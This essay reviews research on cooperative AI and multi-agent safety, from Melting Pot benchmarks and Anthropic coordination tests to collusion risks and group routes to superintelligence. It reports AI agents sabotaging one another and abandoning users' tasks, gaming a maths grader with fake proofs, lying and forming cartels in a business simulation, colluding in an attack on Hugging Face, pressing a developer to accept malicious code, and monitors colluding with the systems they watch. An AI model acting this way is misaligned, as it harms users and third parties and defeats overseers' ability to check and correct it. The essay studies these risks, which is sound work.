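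Agents are tested with strangers because those that train together may learn a routine that works perfectly in their own group and fails with anyone else. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a later version, warns that such habits can be extremely brittle. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot has a mode for each case. In "visitor" mode, a few of the tested agents join a group with its own habits, and in "resident" mode, they are the majority and a few strangers join them. A third mode fills the game with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

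Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward, the obvious way to produce cooperation, often coped worse with unfamiliar situations than agents trained to maximise their own reward. Hughes and colleagues had already warned that group rewards make agents too dependent on their training partners.

Melting Pot's main score can still reward exploitation because it averages the tested agents' rewards and leaves out the strangers' rewards. Leibo and colleagues suggest tracking the strangers' rewards too, but only as a secondary measure. The suite also includes purely competitive games, so a good overall result does not necessarily show cooperation.

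### Do stronger language models cooperate more?

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier work on unfamiliar situations to language models, through a contest in Concordia, a text-based simulation. Several people from the earlier work took part, including Leibo, as did Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

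Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is more useful for comparing stronger and weaker models, because the company ran the same tests on several generations of Claude, from the smaller Sonnet line through Opus to Mythos, the most capable.

In one test, three copies of a model, initially unaware of each other, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other, for instance by disabling accounts or running scripts that kept shutting down the other copies' programs.

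Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though the Mythos models often locked the others out first. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between their versions and let the winner keep the program. An agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. Its rivals lost and gave way gracefully. This is fairly close to the negotiating skill Dafoe described, but the losers also gave up the job their users had asked them to do.

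Another test better separates cooperation from other abilities. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. No agent had a reason to mislead the others. The weaker models could solve the problem alone when given all the facts, but failed to share what they knew in a group, which is the sort of gap Graepel and his co-authors had in mind.

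However, Mythos 5 closed most of that gap, which is some evidence for Wiblin's view that capable systems will learn to cooperate anyway. It isn't proof, because the newer model may also have been trained in teamwork, and comparing finished models can't show whether that training or greater general ability caused the improvement.

The pattern was less clear in programming. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few made it into the program, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents, from a line of smaller models, shared files and still got their changes in.

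Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't come naturally with greater intelligence. That is a fair reading of the programming results but too strong for the other two tests, in which its most capable model did best by a wide margin. The evidence better fits the claim that coordination often improves with intelligence, but not reliably.

Some of the failures came from agents being too alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude agents could talk to each other, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. In a test with a shared job queue, each agent checked the queue up to 30 times a second to try to get its work through. In one run the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This is the apple problem with far more capable agents. The agents coordinated easily as rival sellers, though, and with a private channel they agreed on minimum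 prices by the third round.

### A hundred agents and a broken grader

In a larger experiment, Google DeepMind researchers gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every successful solution in a shared library. The researchers forbade cheating and warned the agents that the graders would catch it.

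After 57 minutes, the group had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent got fake proofs past the automatic grader by redefining notation. The trick spread through the library and later through private messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted fake proofs for the other 34.

Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed the trick. Of the 38 that did, nine exploited it, five hesitated and then joined in, and 24 refused and protested. One protester said it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity.

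The five converts were in something like a social dilemma. A problem left the pool once it was solved, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the credit to a cheat. The converts had also seen fake proofs pass, which suggested that the warning was a bluff. The 24 protesters could do very little about the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the complaints channel and agents could not challenge a proof or remove it from the library.

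This experiment is good evidence that institutions matter as much as the agents' abilities. The agents all ran the same model under the same ban, yet some cheated and others staged a boycott, so cooperativeness wasn't a fixed trait of the model. A working appeals process might have helped more than a better model. But Google DeepMind tested only Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would have cheated less.

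### Skill, reward or prompt?

Good behaviour in these experiments can have causes other than skill at cooperating. The protesters may have been obeying the instruction not to cheat. At least one of them also suspected that the exercise was a test, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently elsewhere.

Bad behaviour can come from the experiment's set-up as well. Anthropic's three programmers might never have fought if somebody had told them about one another. Anthropic believes its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but aren't disposed to act on this unprompted. If adding one sentence to the prompt fixes the problem, the test measured the prompt as much as the model. But three quite different sets of instructions made little difference to the fantasy game, so prompts don't explain everything.

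Training data also complicates experiments with language models, because it includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. A model may recognise the game, and its answer could then repeat what textbooks recommend. Tests like the job queue are harder to recognise, probably because they look more like real work.

The older experiments avoid this problem, but they can't show a general skill either. Melting Pot tests training methods, and an agent trained on one of its games can't necessarily play another, because the observations and available actions may differ. A high score across the suite would mean that a method produces good specialists. Language models can use the same abilities to negotiate, manage a shared budget and work on a programming project, so researchers can check whether the models that cooperate well in one task also do so in the others.

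Such a check would need to combine features that existing tests have only separately. Anthropic's test with scattered facts has a solo score to compare with the group's, but the agents in each group were copies of one model. Melting Pot has unfamiliar partners but leaves their rewards out of the main score. Neither Anthropic's experiments nor Google DeepMind's included human players, so the best evidence here on how agents do as partners for humans is still Capture the Flag, in which nobody could talk or make deals.

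## Would more cooperative AI be safer?

Graepel and his co-authors want to add cooperation to a list of research goals that already includes safety, so they have to show that safety work doesn't already cover it. They distinguish cooperation from alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what the people it serves intend. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the person is in charge and the machine's job is to serve. Cooperation is mainly "horizontal", because it involves several parties whose preferences all count, and researchers take those preferences as given. If alignment succeeds, a person and their AI system have a common interest, and most of the difficulty in cooperating arises when they deal with others.

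### Two faithful assistants

Suppose Carla's AI assistant is selling her desk and David's assistant is trying to buy it for him. The desk is worth £40 to Carla. It is worth either £60 or £100 to David, and Carla's assistant thinks these equally likely. If Carla's assistant asks for £55, David's assistant will accept in either case and Carla will gain £15. If it asks for £95, David's assistant will accept half the time and Carla will gain £27.50 on average, so a faithful assistant asks for £95.

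If the desk is worth £60 to David, his assistant refuses and there is no sale, even though a price of £50 would have left both users £10 better off. David's assistant could explain that he values the desk at only £60, but it would have a reason to say the same if he valued it at £100, so Carla's assistant can't trust the claim. Haggling doesn't solve the problem either, because if Carla's assistant were known to lower its price after a refusal, David's would always refuse the first offer.

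Both assistants already serve their users perfectly, so aligning them better wouldn't produce a sale. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe suggested two remedies. The users could put their assistants in a sealed "box" that releases only a proposed deal or a notice that there isn't one, so neither side would need to worry about revealing too much. Or both sides could tell a trusted mediator what they want, ideally with proof, and let the mediator propose terms. In the desk sale, most of the benefit would come from the proof, because David's assistant could still make false claims inside a box.

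### Does alignment have to come first?

The same thing can happen when much more than a sale is at stake. In a multipolar outcome, many powerful AI systems serve different parties and none of them dominates. Dafoe imagines rival great powers whose systems all do exactly what their governments want, which could include preparing for war with each other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and 42 colleagues, who don't include Graepel, also warn that aligning agents with different parties can't prevent conflict if the parties' interests diverge.

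Harm can also occur when nobody wants a conflict. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and caused a sell-off that wiped out trillions of dollars on paper, until emergency rules halted trading. Dafoe mentions a similar military worry, that automated systems could escalate a crisis faster than people can review their decisions. Armies can't undo an attack the way stock exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades.

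Dafoe argues that good outcomes might not require a full solution to alignment. If everyone knew the limits within which AI systems could be trusted, a well-coordinated world could agree to stay within them. Global coordination would therefore be valuable, but more cooperative AI might not bring it about, because governments may fail to agree for reasons that have little to do with their negotiators' skill.

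The opposing view, that alignment must come first, is also found within the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *7 Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, argues that a misaligned system that is good at influencing others would be much more dangerous than one that isn't. It concludes that researchers should be very careful about advancing such skills until they are confident of solving alignment. The course compares this to inventing fast cars and seat belts, where the number of deaths depends on which comes first.

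This objection also shows that the vertical and horizontal problems are hard to separate. Many plans for controlling AI use some AI systems to watch others. If three monitors each miss 10% of bad behaviour and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same case only one time in a thousand. But if the monitors cooperate with the system they are watching, they may report nothing. Dafoe thinks such collusion is probably one of the biggest downsides of Cooperative AI for safety, although he still favours the research because he considers global coordination so important.

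The objection is much stronger for some kinds of research than others. A better understanding of people's weaknesses could directly help a misaligned system, but a trusted mediator for desk sales would help it little. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for tools that help cooperation more than coercion. Their candidates include contracts that bind both sides, hardware that can verify what a party has observed, and norms against lying. These mostly fall under research on commitment and institutions, where the case for separate research is also stronger.

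### Many agents as one superintelligence

Graepel returned to coordination in 2026, this time in a report on how AI might progress from about human level to ASI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes ASI as more capable than large organisations of people. Graepel wrote the report with 13 others, including Dafoe and Leibo. They published it in June and revised it in November.

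One of the four routes they consider is a very large group of agents. Even if no single agent were much cleverer than a person, the group might act like an automated company and solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Developers might design such a group, or it might emerge from a market in which agents buy and sell services.

These agents would have some advantages over human staff. They could all be copies of one system with the same goal, and they could communicate so quickly that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. The number of AI workers could also grow about 25-fold each year, according to a rough estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. At that rate, 1,000 agents would become 625,000 in two years.

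They also describe a way for a group of agents to improve itself through specialisation, which they call "Cooperative RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Suppose a group has enough computing power for 100 agents, and specialising lets each do the same work with 20% less. The group can now run 125 agents, which can divide the work more finely. If this saves another 20%, it can run 156. The growth continues only while further specialisation saves computing power.

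Genewein and colleagues don't know whether this effect will be large or small. People benefit from specialising partly because it takes years to learn a profession, whereas a general AI model can often become a specialist with a new prompt. Genewein's team thinks groups of agents today gain mainly from working in parallel. Anthropic's 80-agent attempts to build a game show that a larger group isn't always better.

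The 2020 paper treats cooperation mainly as a way for parties to make one another better off. In *From AGI to ASI*, coordination is also a source of power. A group of AIs that could do the work of a research institute could speed up medical research, but it could also be much harder to stop than any of its members. Whether such a group makes people safer depends on its goals and who can control it.

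The report leaves those questions open. Genewein and colleagues ask how people could steer groups of AGIs, what would make single systems and groups easier to align, and how groups could resist the spread of falsehoods. They also ask how people could maintain their position in mixed groups where the machines think and communicate much faster. To keep the report focused on technology, they assume that alignment will be solved well enough, but they warn that this is "by no means a given". Their analysis therefore can't establish whether a superintelligent group would be safe.

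They point to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, by Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, including Leibo (2026), on how to build a superintelligence that cooperates well with people. The paper objects to training AI as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. Once people start using a system, they and other systems adapt to it, so the past becomes a poor guide. For example, a navigation app that sends every driver down a quiet street soon makes it busy. Trivedi and colleagues want researchers to test AI with partners that adapt, and to design it to preserve human agency. Their argument is a good reason not to expect skill at solitary tasks to produce cooperation, but a very capable system might still notice that people had changed and adjust.

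### How cooperation can backfire

In 2020, Graepel and his co-authors discussed the dangers of their own proposal, including that cooperation can harm those who aren't part of it. Criminals can use online reputation systems to find partners they trust, and companies can agree to keep prices high. Dafoe later added that people could be left out if AI systems became much better at cooperating with each other than with humans.

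Another danger is that many of the same skills are useful for coercion. An agent that understands what others need also knows what they fear losing. If others believe what it says, it can make credible threats as well as promises, and if it can spot deception, it may also learn to deceive.

The paper's remaining concern is that cooperation often relies on coercion and rivalry. A contract works partly because a court can punish whoever breaks it, and competition between groups can push members of each group to work together. It may therefore be hard to teach AI to cooperate without also teaching it to coerce and compete.

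*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an example that supports this concern. Anthropic had trained Claude to carry out business tasks and resist hostile agents. Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a competitive business simulation called Vending Bench Arena. When Anthropic left this training out of a later model, Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is encouraging, but a negotiator needs to resist exploitation, so leaving out such training isn't a complete answer.

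### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents may fail to cooperate, whether they have the same goal (miscoordination) or different goals (conflict), or they may cooperate when people don't want them to (collusion). Making agents better at cooperating should help with the first two problems but could make collusion worse.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses three recent incidents, two of them cases of unwanted coordination. In one, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated in a way nobody had intended and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer software developer to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated with one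 another.

In the other incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used several Claude agents for a spying campaign. Safeguards that checked the agents' tasks separately did not detect the overall purpose. This is closer to the danger of exclusion than to agents turning on their users, because the agents served the hackers at other people's expense.

The OpenAI case is the most informative about the risks of training agents to work together. OpenAI believes that teaching agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped make them defer to the group. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing it. This is a real drawback of training for teamwork, but obeying a group differs from the cooperative competence that Graepel and his co-authors want. A faithful negotiator should be able to refuse a bad deal, even one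 that all its peers have accepted.

The agents also seem to have been poorly aligned before they cooperated. According to Anderson, they probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and was using models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Cooperation still made matters worse, because the agents encouraged each other and shared what they had found.

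Anderson cites research which found that agents that each accept correction can still resist it as a group. Checking each agent separately wouldn't have been enough to detect this, which supports the case for studying groups. He also reports that the safety documents companies publish with new models include very few tests of multi-agent behaviour.

It is harder to say what a safe agent should do instead. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that wanted and unwanted coordination look so similar that training an agent for one will tend to produce the other. One reader replied that collusion is a secret agreement. If so, developers could look for secrecy. But when METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, investigated the OpenAI agents, they found that the agents only rarely seemed to want to avoid detection by people. A rule against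 secrecy would therefore have missed much of what went wrong.

Rules about who may do what, and someone to enforce them, look more promising. Genewein and colleagues draw this lesson from the mathematics experiment in which some agents protested against cheating but had no power to stop it. They add that AI whistleblowers would need protection from collusion and persuasion. In the Hugging Face incident, Anderson knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the others.

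### Would everyone gain?

Despite the dangers, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large increases in cooperative competence tend to do more good than harm if they are widely shared. They give three arguments for this. In the 2025 interview, Dafoe said the hypothesis was probably true but needed investigation.

They first argue that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. When cooperation is widespread, the benefits should often exceed the harm. But a side effect can easily outweigh the main effect. Suppose two companies make a product for £4 each. Ten customers would pay up to £10 for it and another ten would pay up to £6. If competition keeps the price at £4, the customers gain £80 (10 × £6 plus 10 × £2) and the companies make no profit. If the companies agree to charge £10, they sell to ten customers and make £60. The customers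 lose their £80 gain, so companies and customers together are £20 worse off.

Someone who accepts the hypothesis might reply that the customers should get better at cooperating too. Their AI assistants might form a buyers' group and bargain for a lower price. This could work, but two companies can organise more easily than twenty strangers, so the companies could gain more bargaining power even if both sides' skills improved equally.

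The second argument is that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, while improvements in cooperation add up. If all chess players train harder, nobody gains much of an advantage, but if everyone becomes a better partner, everyone benefits. This is plausible as long as rivals improve at about the same rate, though even then they have spent time and money competing. If some fall behind, the others may be able to coerce them.

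Dafoe and colleagues admit that this argument works best when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive coercion, they cite nuclear deterrence, noting that the world has not seen more destruction since nuclear weapons were invented. But that record doesn't show that deterrence is safe. A 10% chance of a war that would kill a billion people means 100 million expected deaths, even though there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. Dafoe seems to have moved towards this view, saying in 2025 that nuclear brinkmanship had arguably done more harm in expectation than the world wars.

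Deterrence would probably be even less reliable among AI agents, because it depends on each side knowing who attacked and having time to think before responding. Neither condition is certain when thousands of agents act at machine speed and some are hard to trace to an owner.

The third argument is that, historically, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, more parasitic ones, as when single cells became animals and tribes became cities and states. But a group can win because it is stronger, without its members being better off. Dafoe himself said in the interview that the median person's health and welfare probably fell for a long time after the agricultural revolution. Genewein and colleagues warn that rivalry between groups favours technologies that make them more competitive, regardless of their effect on human welfare. Wiblin added the example of factory farming,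 in which people cooperate efficiently at the expense of animals that can't bargain with them.

All three arguments are more convincing if the gains are widely shared, and there is little reason to assume they will be by default. Hammond and colleagues list "agentic inequality" among the ethical problems of multi-agent AI. If groups become more powerful as they add agents, as Genewein and colleagues think possible, most of the advantage could go to whoever can pay for the most computing power. A landlord with a thousand agents could compare every tenant's finances and coordinate with other landlords, while each tenant has one assistant. Making all the agents better at cooperating wouldn't necessarily help the tenants. A mediator that either side can use for free might help them more, provided the landlord can't refuse to take part.
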